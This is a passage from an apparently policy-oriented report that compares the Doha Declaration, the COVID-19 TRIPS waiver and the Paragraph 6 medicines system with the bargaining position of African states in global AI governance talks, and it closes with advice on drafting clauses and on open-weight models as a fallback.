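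3. **Early to mid-2022.** The United States, the EU, India and South Africa negotiated privately. Once their text was public, the argument was about whether the WTO could afford to fail.

The proposal shrank at nearly every stage:

| Date | Text | Products | Duration | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | India and South Africa | Anything to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19 | Open to negotiation | Any member |
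| May 2021 | India, South Africa and co-sponsors | Health products, including vaccines, tests and treatments | At least three years | Any member |
| May 2022 | Four-party text | Vaccines | Three or five years | Developing countries, possibly excluding large vaccine exporters |
| 17 June 2022 | WTO decision | Vaccines | Five years | Developing countries that had not opted out, as China had |

The final decision let governments authorise the production of patented vaccines without the owner's consent, but it did not waive the rules on copyright, designs or trade secrets. India's commerce minister said during the conference that the text was "nothing near a TRIPS waiver". A headline on Health GAP's *COVID-19* page calls the four-party text "an Abomination". Members gave themselves until December 2022 to decide whether to add tests and treatments, but they missed the deadline. *States, global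 power and access to medicines* reports that later attempts to extend the waiver also failed.

Fischer and colleagues conclude that both sides' increasingly extreme language drew in heads of state but made compromise harder. Stalemate suited the opponents, who only had to prevent a change. It also drew attention away from other ways to increase production. When the WTO's new director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, convened a meeting in April 2021 on supply chains and export rules as well as patents, campaigners accused her of undermining the waiver.

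Public documents are good evidence of how the arguments changed but weaker evidence that the arguments caused the delay, because governments with large drug industries had reason to stall whatever the campaigners said. DAWN (2023), a feminist network, accuses rich countries of stalling on purpose.

### Why a similar argument won less

A lack of moral language does not explain why the waiver's supporters failed. *A Needle in a Haystack?* (Perehudoff, Qazilbash and Figueras de Vries, 2022) examines references to human rights by 26 members and two groups in 35 WTO documents, and draws on interviews with six people, four of them negotiators. In this sample, 14 members or groups explicitly mentioned human rights in 2001, and 12 did so in 2020–2022. The sample was chosen to include the governments most likely to use such language, so the figures do not describe the whole WTO. Still, rights language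 was about as common in both periods, though the results were very different.

Harsh language is not a convincing explanation either, because ministers reached an agreement in 2001 even though campaigners accused the United States of putting corporate profits before lives. Several other differences probably mattered more.

The waiver's supporters had no equivalent of Cipla's pill, and their case was harder to explain on television than a choice between $10,000 and $350. Addor, a senior official at Switzerland's patent office, points out in *How (Not) to Sleepwalk into the Next Pandemic!* (2023) that no COVID-19 vaccine was yet available when India and South Africa proposed the waiver, and stresses that companies soon formed hundreds of partnerships to develop and make vaccines. A factory that wanted to copy an mRNA vaccine, the type made by Pfizer and Moderna, needed know-how that no waiver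 would have forced companies to share. Patents were still an obstacle. Fischer and colleagues cite 113 patent families covering mRNA vaccines, and manufacturers in South Africa reported that such barriers slowed their work.

Opponents had also learned to use their critics' vocabulary. South Africa used terms related to "equity" in 12 of the 16 documents that quoted it, and the EU did so in 11 of 17. The EU, Britain and Japan could point to their contributions to COVAX, the international programme that bought vaccines for poorer countries. They could say that they wanted access for all by other means, so they did not have to argue against it as Switzerland had to at Doha.

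India and South Africa asked for more than the Doha coalition had, because they wanted members to suspend TRIPS obligations rather than confirm what the agreement already allowed. Delay also hurt the waiver more than it hurt the Doha campaign. AIDS was going to remain a crisis for decades, but by mid-2022 the world had enough COVID-19 vaccine overall, although poor countries still lacked their share.

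The coalition was weaker too. Brazil had been a leader in 2001, but in 2020 it had its own agreements with AstraZeneca and the Chinese company Sinovac to make their vaccines, and Perehudoff and colleagues think a waiver would have given it little more. The sponsors could not easily have forced a vote. A waiver needs the support of three-quarters of members, which at the time meant 123 of 164, and the sponsors were most often said to have the support of just over 100.

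Bargaining power probably decided the outcome. At Doha, rich countries had needed the coalition's consent to a new trade round. In June 2022 the WTO needed a success, and almost any agreed text would have counted as one. The sponsors were under as much pressure as their opponents, since they too would have been blamed for a failed conference. Campaigners had changed the American position, as they had over South Africa, but this time the EU held out.

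### What civil society groups want from AI rules

Two coalitions set out their aims in the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They addressed it in July to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and other groups discuss AI rules. They made five demands:

- End "AI extractivism". The coalitions object that AI companies depend on the South's cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water while its people have little say and gain little.
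- Apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which all states have duties but richer ones have heavier duties.
- Hold companies to account for abuses in the supply chains for data and AI.
- Write rules on data that lead to global equity.
- Invest in "global public compute", meaning computing power that serves the public instead of a few companies.

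The coalitions dismissed the "many summits" on AI, which by then included the one India hosted in February 2026, for failing to deal with these problems. They agree that a handful of American and Chinese companies hold too much power. By their figures, these companies control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. But they have no single demand that a minister could accept or refuse, comparable to the 2001 sentence about protecting public health. Ending extractivism would take hundreds of laws and contracts, and a government could endorse all five points without changing anything.

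African governments also do not yet share these campaigners' priorities. According to Iluobe and Selvan, the governments have written little about corporate power. None of the statement's five demands is specifically about testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, so it would give an African delegate in talks on AI safety standards less ready-made help than Third World Network's briefings gave delegates in 2001.

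### Whether AI has an issue as concrete as AIDS drugs

Campaigners for access to AIDS drugs could point to the people who were suffering, name a remedy and its price, identify the rule that blocked it, and take their complaint to an organisation that could change the rule. No current AI issue offers all four advantages.

Public compute comes closest on price. A campaign could compare what a university in Kampala and one in California pay for an hour on the same chip, and work out how many researchers a given sum would support. But the main obstacle for most African users is a lack of money and electricity, not a clause that negotiators could reinterpret. The campaign would be asking rich governments to spend money, and they can refuse without appearing to forbid anything.

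The workers who label data and filter violent material for AI companies could give the most powerful testimony. They are identifiable people with specific employers and wages, and a company could improve their conditions quickly. But their complaint is about labour law and contracts, so winning it would not give African governments a say over frontier models.

Frontier safety is the least concrete demand. A patient in Soweto could describe being unable to buy a drug, but nobody can yet describe being harmed by an AI system that escaped human control. Campaigners would have to rely on test results and expert warnings, much as the waiver's supporters had to rely on arguments about patent families.

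A delegation could still make a narrower demand, for example that developers test a model's safeguards in Swahili or Hausa before selling it to African hospitals. Researchers could check whether the safeguards worked, journalists could publish the results, and a regulator could make the test a condition of sale. But someone would first have to collect the evidence, as TAC did for the South African court.

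### Northern agendas and simplified claims

Critics of such campaigns object that organisations in rich countries choose the issues, pay for the work and then present it as the voice of the poor. In 2001 many of the best-known groups were indeed European or American. Forman answers a related charge, that human rights are a Western project imposed on the South, by pointing out that Southern social movements helped create those rights. TAC, for example, based its case on the country's constitution and later sued the South African government. The African Group also requested the WTO session.

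The objection has more force against the choice of subject. AIDS in Africa moved voters in rich countries, but their sympathy did not automatically extend to other patients. When Thailand issued compulsory licences in 2006 and 2007 for two AIDS drugs and a heart medicine, Abbott, one of the patent owners, said it would register no new drugs there. The United States put Thailand on its priority watch list. Forman concludes that the public had come to accept exceptions to patents for AIDS in Africa but not for poor people's medicines in general, even though the Doha Declaration covers health as a whole.

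Arguments that work abroad may also differ from those that work at home. *Framing the National Interest* examined Kenya's debates over its TRIPS law in 2001 and an anti-counterfeiting law in 2008, and found that both sides appealed to the national interest. A ministry that borrows an international campaign's language may still have to make a different case to its own parliament.

The second common complaint is that campaigners simplify. A negotiator who opposed the COVID-19 waiver told Perehudoff and colleagues that its supporters were "manipulating" the public's ignorance of how intellectual property works. Some claims in 2001 deserved similar criticism. Oxfam said in its petition that 14 million people in developing countries died each year from treatable diseases, including tuberculosis, and called the high cost of medicines a key factor. But Heywood notes that the last new tuberculosis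 treatment was more than 30 years old, so its patents would have expired long before.

Campaigners can fairly reply that every public argument leaves things out, and that the industry also simplified when it called legal copying piracy. But that reply does not help a delegate whom an opponent has caught repeating a wrong number. The groups that responded to Attaran and Gillespie-White did better by conceding other barriers and then showing where patents mattered most. A delegation can use a campaign's slogan in public, but before it puts the campaign's figures in a negotiating paper, it should check them itself and ask who paid for them.

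## Writing a clause that works and defending it after signature

In paragraph 6 of the Doha Declaration, ministers postponed deciding how countries without drug factories could use compulsory licences. WTO members agreed on a solution in August 2003, but only Rwanda has imported medicine under it since then.

The obstacle was the export limit in Article 31(f), where lawyers usually read the word "predominantly" as "more than half". If an African government wanted 10 million tablets from a Canadian factory, the factory would also have had to sell more than 10 million in Canada, where the patent holder was already supplying patients.

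Until January 2005, India did not have to grant drug patents, so importers could avoid the problem by buying from Indian factories, which needed no licence. Most older drugs stayed available after that, but companies could now patent new ones in India, the main supplying country.

### How the Paragraph 6 system works

The system lifts the limit on exports and puts conditions on each order instead:

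1. **Notification.** The importing government tells the TRIPS Council which drug it needs and how much. The council does not have to approve the request. Unless the country is a least developed one, its government must also state that local industry cannot make enough of the drug. If the drug is under patent there, the government must grant its own compulsory licence, though a least developed country can rely on its exemption from drug patents.
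2. **Export licence.** A manufacturer abroad applies to its own government for a compulsory licence, normally after asking the patent holder for a voluntary one. The licence covers only the quantity needed, and all of it must go to the importer that gave notice.
3. **Labelling.** The manufacturer marks the goods as made under the system. It must also use special packaging, or a special colour or shape, if this is feasible and does not raise the price significantly.
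4. **Publication.** Before shipping, the manufacturer posts the quantities and distinguishing features on a website. The exporting government reports the licence to the council.
5. **Payment.** The patent holder receives a royalty in the exporting country only, based on what the licence is worth to the importing country.
6. **Safeguards.** The importing government takes reasonable measures, within its means, to stop anyone re-exporting the drugs. Other governments must give patent holders legal means to block diverted goods.

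If at least half the members of a regional trade agreement are least developed countries, a member that makes or imports a drug under a compulsory licence may export it to other members with the same health problem. An African trade bloc could therefore combine its members' orders.

None of these steps is very hard, and Abbott (2003), in *Trade Diplomacy, the Rule of Law and the Problem of Asymmetric Risks*, thought notification would add almost nothing to the cost. Several governments still feared that powerful countries would treat a notice as a reason to visit the importer's capital and hint at lost market access or withheld International Monetary Fund loans. Abbott considered this a serious concern, given what had happened to South Africa.

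Manufacturers had a different reason to hesitate. The licence covers one product, one destination and a fixed quantity, which makes it hard to reach the scale that keeps generic drugs cheap. The system depends on companies that need to make a profit, but when WTO members adopted it, the chairman of the General Council read out a statement saying that they should not use it for industrial or commercial aims.

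### Rwanda's order, 2007–2009

Canada changed its patent law in May 2004 to let its companies export under the system, and the change took effect a year later. Apotex, a Canadian generic manufacturer, developed a tablet that combined three AIDS drugs on which other companies held Canadian patents. It then had to find a buyer, because it could not get a licence without naming the importing country.

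| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2007 | Rwanda notifies the WTO that it expects to import 260,000 packs over two years |
| September 2007 | Canada's Commissioner of Patents grants Apotex a two-year licence |
| October 2007 | Canada reports the licence to the WTO |
| May 2008 | Apotex wins Rwanda's public tender |
| September 2008 | Apotex sends the first shipment |
| September 2009 | Apotex sends the second and last shipment |

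Each pack held 60 tablets, so the order came to 15.6 million. At two tablets a day, that was enough to treat about 21,400 people for a year. Apotex charged 19.5 US cents a tablet, or roughly $142 per patient per year and about $3 million for the whole order.

The first shipment left 14 months after Rwanda's notice and five years after WTO members had agreed on the system. Canada's patent office caused little of that delay. Eight of the 14 months passed between the granting of the licence and the end of Rwanda's tender. Apotex could have lost the tender to an Indian competitor, which would have left it with a licence to supply Rwanda but no buyer there. The company called it "almost a miracle" that Rwanda might get any drugs under the Canadian law, and it has not used the law again.

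### Bolivia's attempt, 2021

Bolivia told the WTO in February 2021 that it intended to use the system. In May it gave notice that it needed 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine, which a small Canadian company, Biolyse, had agreed to make. Johnson & Johnson would not grant a voluntary licence. Canadian law allows compulsory licences for export only for products on a list attached to the Patent Act, which included no COVID-19 vaccine. The government could have added one without going back to parliament but never did, and Bolivia received no doses under the system.

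A licence would not have guaranteed vaccines. Biolyse specialised in cancer drugs and would have needed to learn the process and obtain regulatory approval without the patent holder's help. But Bolivia had completed its part of the procedure, and the WTO rules did not oblige Canada to complete the rest.

### Why governments agreed to a weak mechanism

Morin and Gold (2010), in *Consensus-Seeking, Distrust and Rhetorical Entrapment*, asked why governments had adopted a mechanism that suited the drug business so badly. They held 54 confidential interviews, mostly in 2006 and 2007, with officials, campaigners, company representatives and others involved. They also used a computer to analyse word frequencies in more than 100 press releases and open letters. The press releases showed how organisations wanted to appear, and the interviews gave a better idea of what their staff believed.

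Drug companies' public texts used words such as "partnership", "shared" and "together" more often than chance would predict, by 2.78 standard deviations. For words associated with aid, such as "humanitarian", the figure was 5.8, and the companies used them more than any other group, including the campaigners. In the interviews, however, many people talked about "a war" and "an enemy". Twelve officials acknowledged that generic manufacturers had shown little interest in the mechanism, and people who worked with those manufacturers called it a "predictable failure". Morin and Gold conclude that the participants knew the mechanism was flawed when they agreed to it.

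Their explanation starts with the subject of the negotiations. A government can boast that a trade deal helps its exporters, but not that it raises the price of medicine in Africa. So after Doha, everyone had to appeal to shared values and be seen to look for a solution that all could accept. WTO rules allowed three-quarters of the members to adopt an interpretation of TRIPS by vote, but nobody requested a vote, even when the United States was the only government still resisting.

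But the participants distrusted one another too much for arguments to change anyone's mind. Fourteen interviewees doubted the motives of officials from developing countries, and others suspected that generic companies were paying campaigners. Nobody could leave the talks without looking indifferent to the sick. According to Morin and Gold, the easiest solution was a text that threatened no important participant's material interests, which they call an "unworking agreement". Trade officials could present it as proof that the WTO was flexible, drug companies could use it to repair their reputations after the South African lawsuit, and campaigners could take credit for changing a WTO treaty.

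Abbott, who advised developing countries during the talks, gives more weight to bargaining power. In Abbott's account, those countries "stuck together better than the average family" against threats and pressure on individual delegates, and the result was a net gain. Benvenisti and Downs (2004), in *Distributive Politics and International Institutions*, also stress power but view the outcome less favorably. They call the August 2003 text a significant retreat from an earlier draft that the United States had blocked. This judgment is too harsh on the legal text, which had hardly changed since December 2002, but the chairman's statement did make the deal less attractive to generic companies.

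Morin and Gold's interviews are better evidence that people were disappointed with the system than that they foresaw its failure. Most took place more than three years after the decision, when the system had not delivered a single tablet and interviewees could easily say they had always expected it to fail. Many of them were Canadian, and some of the bleakest remarks were about Canada's "bill" rather than the WTO decision. Still, the study identifies an avoidable mistake. Generic manufacturers had to make the system work, but they took much less part in the negotiations than the patent holders or most campaign groups.

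### What changed after Doha

Governments used other TRIPS flexibilities much more often. In a 2018 paper in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, 't Hoen and three co-authors counted 176 instances in 89 countries between 2001 and 2016 in which governments used the flexibilities to obtain medicines or took steps to do so. In 100 of these, the government issued or considered a compulsory licence or a licence for its own public use. In another 40, a least developed country relied on its exemption from drug patents. Governments carried out 152 of the 176 measures.

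These figures can be consistent with Attaran and Gillespie-White's 2001 finding that companies had patented few AIDS drugs in most African countries, which would have left governments few patents to override. Attaran and Gillespie-White counted patents, while the 176 instances are government actions. A health ministry may declare that it will not enforce patents, without checking whether any exist, simply so that a nervous supplier will ship the drugs. The 176 instances therefore suggest that legal uncertainty was a real obstacle, which the Declaration reduced, but they do not prove that patents had blocked 176 purchases.

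It is harder to say how much of this activity Doha caused. The count starts in 2001, so it includes no earlier years for comparison, and large new funds for AIDS treatment soon gave governments money to buy drugs. About 78% of the instances concerned HIV/AIDS and related diseases. Governments used the same rights far less for cancer or heart disease, although the rights apply equally to those diseases.

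The flexibilities can also save money even when no country uses them, because a company facing a possible compulsory licence has a reason to lower its price. Benvenisti and Downs describe how ten Latin American countries, including Argentina, Mexico and Chile, negotiated jointly for AIDS drugs while the Paragraph 6 talks were under way. The countries rejected the multinationals' offers and bought from a group of mostly generic manufacturers, at less than half the price Caribbean countries had negotiated in 2002.

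Governments that did use compulsory licences on a large scale could gain substantially. Gopakumar reports in *The looming spectre of ‘non-violation complaints’* that Thailand saved $370 million over five years by using generic versions of seven patented medicines, and treated 84,158 more patients. Gopakumar works for Third World Network, which campaigns for wider use of such licences.

### How governments lose what they have won

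A right in TRIPS is only a permission, and a government can sign it away in another treaty. Lawyers call obligations stricter than those in TRIPS "TRIPS-plus", and rich countries usually obtain them in bilateral or regional trade deals. Morocco signed such a deal with the United States in June 2004, less than three years after the Doha Declaration. It let patent owners block parallel imports, which the Declaration had left to each government to decide. The two countries also stated in letters that the deal's intellectual property chapter did not prevent necessary measures to protect public health, but such letters give a cautious official less assurance than the right itself.

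The Moroccan deal also included data exclusivity, which can weaken a compulsory licence without mentioning it. A generic company normally gets its drug approved by showing that it is equivalent to the original and relying on the original company's clinical trials. Under data exclusivity, the regulator cannot approve a generic this way for a fixed period, often five years. Unless the law exempts compulsory licences, a government might then license a factory to make a drug that its own regulator cannot approve.

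More recent deals affect national rules on what can be patented. Section 3(d) of India's Patents Act refuses patents on new forms of known drugs unless they work significantly better. The Swiss company Novartis challenged the section in Indian courts and lost, and the US government regularly lists it as a trade barrier. Argentina had a similar rule, which its trade agreement with the Trump administration requires it to repeal "expeditiously", according to Gopakumar.

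Pressure can work without a new treaty. When Congress approved the WTO agreements, it amended Section 301, the American law on unfair trade practices, to permit action over intellectual property even against a country that complies with TRIPS. Abbott concluded that no set of rules would be adequate if powerful governments threatened others for using them, unless the rules penalised the threats. One of Abbott's ideas was to use competition law to prosecute companies that ask their governments to make such threats, on the grounds that they are abusing their market power. But Abbott recognised that a government too frightened to issue a licence would probably be too frightened to prosecute, so a regional body might have to do it on behalf of its members.

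African governments didn't get much support from the WTO itself either. In 2003, 't Hoen asked its secretariat to confirm that least developed countries could ignore drug patents, as the Declaration plainly allowed. The secretariat replied that it had no authority to interpret WTO agreements.

The other losses happen at home. A health minister can use a flexibility only if national law provides for it, and the 1999 revision of the Bangui Agreement left out several that TRIPS allowed. Ratification is also slow. WTO members adopted the permanent version of the Paragraph 6 system in December 2005, and some have still not accepted it. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) noted that the amended TRIPS applied in Côte d'Ivoire but not in neighbouring Ghana, which had not ratified it. Vanuatu was about to accept in November 2026, according to the WTO's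 *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026). The delay has done little harm because the 2003 waiver remains in force for each member until the amendment replaces it.

### The lapse of the moratorium on non-violation complaints

The most recent loss came at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, which ended on 30 March 2026. In a non-violation complaint, a government argues that another government's measure has deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably expect from the agreement, even if the measure broke no rule. A "situation" complaint need not identify any measure.

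At a WTO meeting in December 2025, Colombia gave the example of a rich country that had used price controls to cut the monthly cost of insulin from $400 to $35. TRIPS does not forbid price controls, and a drug's patents stay valid under them. But the patent holder's government could argue that it had expected its companies to earn more from those patents. Even if that government won, the other country would not have to withdraw its price controls. The usual remedy is a negotiated adjustment, often compensation, which a poor country might find hard to afford.

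Article 64.2 of TRIPS barred non-violation and situation complaints for five years, a delay that India had secured with Canada's help in 1993. In 2001, ministers agreed not to bring such complaints until their next conference, and later conferences renewed that promise until it lapsed in Yaoundé. Renewal required consensus. African governments value that rule as a defence, but here it allowed the United States, with Swiss support, to end a protection that the African Group wanted to make permanent.

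Lawyers disagree about whether WTO members can now file non-violation complaints under TRIPS. South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) argues that the complaints remain inapplicable because Article 64.3 required the TRIPS Council to examine their "scope and modalities" and ministers to decide by consensus, and ministers have never done so. It adds that most members, including the EU, Japan and Canada, have long considered such complaints unsuitable for TRIPS. The United States and Switzerland argue that Article 64.1 applies the WTO's general dispute rules to TRIPS, and that Article 64.2 suspended only part of them. In *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired* (2026), Gervais accepts that members may now file complaints but thinks the complaints would be very difficult to win.

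A flood of cases is unlikely. IELP Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) notes that the United States has filed no WTO complaints of any kind since 2019, and that a complainant must show it could not have anticipated the measure, which is hard to do for something as common as price controls. The United States and Switzerland have both said that nobody could use these complaints against measures covered by a TRIPS exception, so Gopakumar's warning that any country issuing a compulsory licence would be "inviting a legal challenge" overstates the risk.

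Gervais expects the effect to appear in bilateral trade talks, where a government can mention a possible complaint without filing it. A ministry planning a price cap may drop the plan because of that hint.

Supporters of the moratorium have something to trade for its return. A separate moratorium on customs duties for digital transmissions lapsed at the same conference, and the United States wants a permanent version. Citing unnamed participants, a Third World Network report by Kanth (2026) in *WTO* suggested that India and others might accept four years of the customs moratorium in exchange for four years of their own. No deal had followed by October, when the WTO's General Council met for two days without making concrete decisions, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported.

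Some commentators see another source of leverage in the AI industry. Many AI companies train their models on copyrighted text and images without permission, relying on exceptions such as "fair use" in American law. *The TRIPS NVC Moratorium Lapsed. That’s the Real Story* argues that copyright owners could now urge governments to challenge those exceptions at the WTO, and that many countries in the Global South will not want to rescue the industry. Before the conference, *The Moratorium the AI Industry Cannot Afford to Lose* had urged Washington to support renewing the moratorium because of this risk.

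This leverage looks weak for now. The United States let the moratorium lapse despite the warning, so the argument will matter only if AI companies begin to lobby for the moratorium's return. African governments would also struggle to threaten a complaint themselves, because the African Group holds that TRIPS does not allow one. They could more credibly tell American technology companies that renewing the moratorium would protect both sides.

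### Four tests for a draft clause

Before accepting a clause, a delegation can ask who must act, at what cost, by when, and what happens if they do not. The answers for four TRIPS provisions differ widely:

| Provision | Who must act | Cost of acting | Deadline | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 6 system | Importing government, manufacturer and exporting government | Paperwork for every order, and possible pressure on the importer | None | No medicine arrives and nobody pays a penalty |
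| Technology transfer under Article 66.2 | Developed countries | Not specified | None for results | Least developed countries can complain, but no agreed amount is overdue |
| Drug patent exemption for least developed countries | Nobody until it expires | None | 2033 | The exemption continues until then |
| Moratorium on non-violation complaints | All members, by consensus | Whatever the last objector demands | Each ministerial conference | The protection lapses |

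The last column matters most to a weak party. Least developed countries keep their exemption until 2033 if the WTO does nothing, but the moratorium ended because ministers failed to act. A coalition that cannot get a permanent rule should at least try to get a temporary one that continues until members agree by consensus to end it. The 2003 waiver has a similar safeguard, since it lasts until the amendment replaces it.

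A weak draft might read: "Members with manufacturing capacity shall endeavour to facilitate exports of medicines to countries in need." This clause names no specific actor and sets no deadline, and a government could comply by holding a meeting. A stronger version might read: "When a least developed country publishes an order for a medicine, any manufacturer may apply to fill it. The exporting member shall grant a licence within 30 days unless it gives written reasons for refusal. If it does neither, the licence takes effect on day 31, at a royalty of 4% of the sale price." The patent office now has a deadline, the manufacturer can calculate its costs, and the exporting member can no longer block a licence by delaying.

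Rich countries would resist such a clause because it would bind them. If the coalition had to give something up, accepting a longer deadline or a higher royalty would be safer than losing the automatic licence. The same choice will arise over clauses on sharing AI's benefits.

The stronger version might still fail in practice. National law would have to let the licence take effect automatically, and the buyer might have to hold a tender, as Rwanda did. A delegation could find such problems before signing by asking a manufacturer to price one real order under the draft and asking a health ministry to list every approval it would need.

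## Choosing where to negotiate on AI, and with what bargaining power

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), of the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that countries without frontier AI companies can still shape the rules for those companies. The Doha Declaration is one of their main examples. They focus on the risk of a global catastrophe from AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and object that research on governing this risk has looked almost entirely at the United States, China and Europe.

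### The argument from narratives

Abungu and colleagues first give technical reasons why some of these countries matter, such as the supercomputers and data centres they may host. They then use examples from international institutions to argue that poorer states have long helped to design world rules. Non-aligned states pressed for a fairer review process under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Developing countries secured the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the UN climate convention. The Group of 77, the largest bloc of developing countries at the UN, won consensus decision-making at UNCTAD.

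Their influence depends partly on the narratives they adopt. A narrative is an account of a problem, with characters and a proposed solution, that political actors construct to win a policy dispute. The paper gives two examples. Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, many developing countries had adopted the narrative that moving away from fossil fuels would slow their growth. At the conference, India argued that rich countries should therefore make the larger cuts. Under the Paris Agreement, developed countries "should" take the lead with economy-wide targets, while others are only encouraged to move towards them. On medicines, South Africa led developing countries in arguing that public health matters more than patents. The African Group then asked for its special session at the WTO, and the Doha Declaration followed.

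If governments in the Global South come to see highly capable AI as essential for development, they may support weaker international rules so that it arrives sooner. At home, they may relax privacy enforcement or accept poor conditions for data workers to attract AI companies. Both would make it easier for someone to build and release a dangerous system. The view that AI is essential for development already had some support in 2023. One report that the paper cites urged African countries to adopt AI because even a fraction of the growth projected for the United States and China would transform their economies. Abungu and colleagues recommend including Global South governments in talks from the start and training their officials on the risks.

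### What two successes can prove

Both examples come from negotiations that ended fairly well for the countries that used the narrative. In the COVID-19 waiver negotiations, South Africa and its allies again argued that health should come before patents, but they won much less than in 2001. A narrative may help a coalition, but it evidently does not decide the outcome.

The two successes also had other causes. India was the world's third-largest emitter of carbon dioxide, so a climate agreement without it would have achieved little. At Doha, rich countries needed the coalition's consent to a new trade round. The wording on climate targets also partly reflects American power. A late draft said that developed countries "shall" take the lead, and the United States would not accept the agreement until this was changed to "should".

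Abungu and colleagues also overstate the effect of the 2001 declaration when they write that it "permitted" flexibilities such as compulsory licensing, which TRIPS had allowed since 1994. The health narrative probably helped governments agree on what to ask for, and it made refusal embarrassing. Such a narrative is still useful to an AI delegation, but only if the other side has some reason to negotiate.

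The warning about development has a similar weakness. African governments would need influence to weaken international rules, just as they would to strengthen them. The warning is more convincing for domestic rules, because governments control their own privacy and labour laws.

The paper's technical arguments apply mainly to India and Singapore, which have supercomputers, data centres or engineers able to adapt advanced models. An African delegation cannot count on the same technical bargaining power. The paper cites a 2023 ranking of national AI capacity in which Singapore came third out of 62 countries, South Africa 55th, Nigeria 60th and Kenya last.

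### How AI talks differ from the WTO in 2001

| | WTO in 2001 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose consent is necessary | Every member's, to launch a trade round | No foreign government's, for domestic laws or new models |
| What African states can trade | Consent to the round | Votes and signatures at the UN and elsewhere, minerals, data, sites for data centres |
| Who holds the technology | Companies in rich countries, but Indian and Brazilian manufacturers could copy many drugs | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
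| Fallback of African states | TRIPS with its existing flexibilities | Commercial AI on the seller's terms, or open-weight models |
| Fallback of the leading powers | No new trade round | Continued AI development under their own laws |
| Speed | Seven months of talks about 20-year patents | Yearly meetings about models that companies replace within months |

The most important difference between the TRIPS negotiations and UN talks on AI is whether the United States has a reason to consent. In 1990 it accepted wording it disliked in Article 31 because it wanted the rest of TRIPS. It wants nothing comparable from UN talks on AI. In a September 2026 speech to the UN General Assembly, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

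Rich countries are divided over AI, as they were over Article 31. President Macron told the same Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and that governments should be able to audit AI systems themselves instead of relying on a few private companies. But a split among rich countries helps African states less when the most powerful one can stay out of the agreement. They may do better by working with the European Union, whose laws already bind American companies that sell there.

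African states have things to trade, but these are spread across many governments and ministries. One country may have cobalt, another cheap electricity, and a third a large market for AI services. Before the first UN Dialogue, Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* warned that foreign powers could use selective incentives to break up a common African position. The United States tried this in October 2001 by offering the poorest coalition members a separate deal on drug patents.

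The United States, the strongest party, would also lose less if AI talks failed than it would have if Doha had failed, because it would keep its companies, chips and domestic laws. Governments that fear losing control of advanced AI have more to lose and are the most likely to value African support. But they already want rules, so winning them over does not bring in the governments that refuse.

Delegations should consider how quickly AI changes when deciding what to ask for. The General Assembly created the UN's AI forums in August 2025, and governments will review the agreement behind them in September 2027. A clause that names particular models or fixes a level of computing power could be out of date by then, while a right to see test results or incident reports would last longer.

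### Drahos's four sources of power

In a 2003 article on WTO negotiations, Drahos traced a state's bargaining power to its market, its commercial intelligence, its ability to enlist other states and non-state actors, and its domestic institutions. The United States used all four to get TRIPS. It threatened to restrict access to its market, learned about foreign laws from its companies, recruited Europe and Japan, and had a trade office that could turn these advantages into demands.

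Market power is African states' weakest form of bargaining power. Okolo and Raji report that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. An AI company could leave most African markets with little immediate loss of income. Common conditions for selling AI across the continent would give African states more bargaining power, but only if the largest economies enforced the conditions even when a company offered one of those economies better terms.

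Access to commercial intelligence is also very uneven. AI companies know what their unreleased models can do, and American officials can ask them. Most African governments have no frontier company to ask, so they depend on published reports and what other governments choose to share. New public sources of test results would help, but only if ministries had staff with time to read them.

African governments' greatest bargaining strength is recruiting allies. They hold 54 of the UN's 193 votes (28%), and they can also find allies in industry. In a speech to the BRICS group of large emerging economies in September 2026, South Africa's president agreed with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, that governments should check and audit AI companies. A delegate can quote such statements when an opponent claims that oversight would make innovation impossible.

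Domestic institutions determine whether a government can use the other three. A regulator that has tested a model in Hausa, for instance, can bring its own evidence to a negotiation. Few African regulators can do that yet. Their governments can more easily assemble a majority for a UN text than check whether a company complies with it.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the leading closed ones. Like Indian generic drugs, they give buyers an alternative.

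Suppose a health ministry pays an American company $500,000 a year for a model that answers nurses' questions, and could run an open-weight model on rented servers for $300,000. (Both prices are invented.) If the open model is good enough for the job, the ministry can credibly threaten to leave when the company raises its price or demands patient records, and it doesn't need a treaty to do so.

The comparison with generic drugs also fails because a model needs chips and reliable electricity every time someone uses it, whereas a patient can take a pill without owning a factory. Africa has about 2% of the world's data centres, according to *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026). A ministry that changes its software supplier but rents servers abroad may still depend on an American cloud company.

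The supply of open-weight models is also less secure than the supply of Indian generic medicines was. Until 2005, Indian law allowed manufacturers to copy foreign medicines without permission. Open-weight models are available because their developers choose to publish them, and the developers could stop, or the Chinese government could stop them. Existing copies would keep working, but they would fall further behind newer models each year.

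India also belonged to the 2001 coalition and shared most of its aims. China joins developing countries in the statements of the "Group of 77 and China", but it also has its own frontier companies and might accept rules that protect their lead. African governments should not assume that China will defend their fallback just because it supplies it.

Open-weight models meet only some of Africa's demands. They make AI cheaper and easier to adapt to local languages, but they do not protect a country from an accident or attack involving someone else's frontier model, and may add to that danger. Abungu and colleagues fear that users could fine-tune an open model into something riskier, and propose that governments require risk assessments from developers who adapt the most advanced open models.

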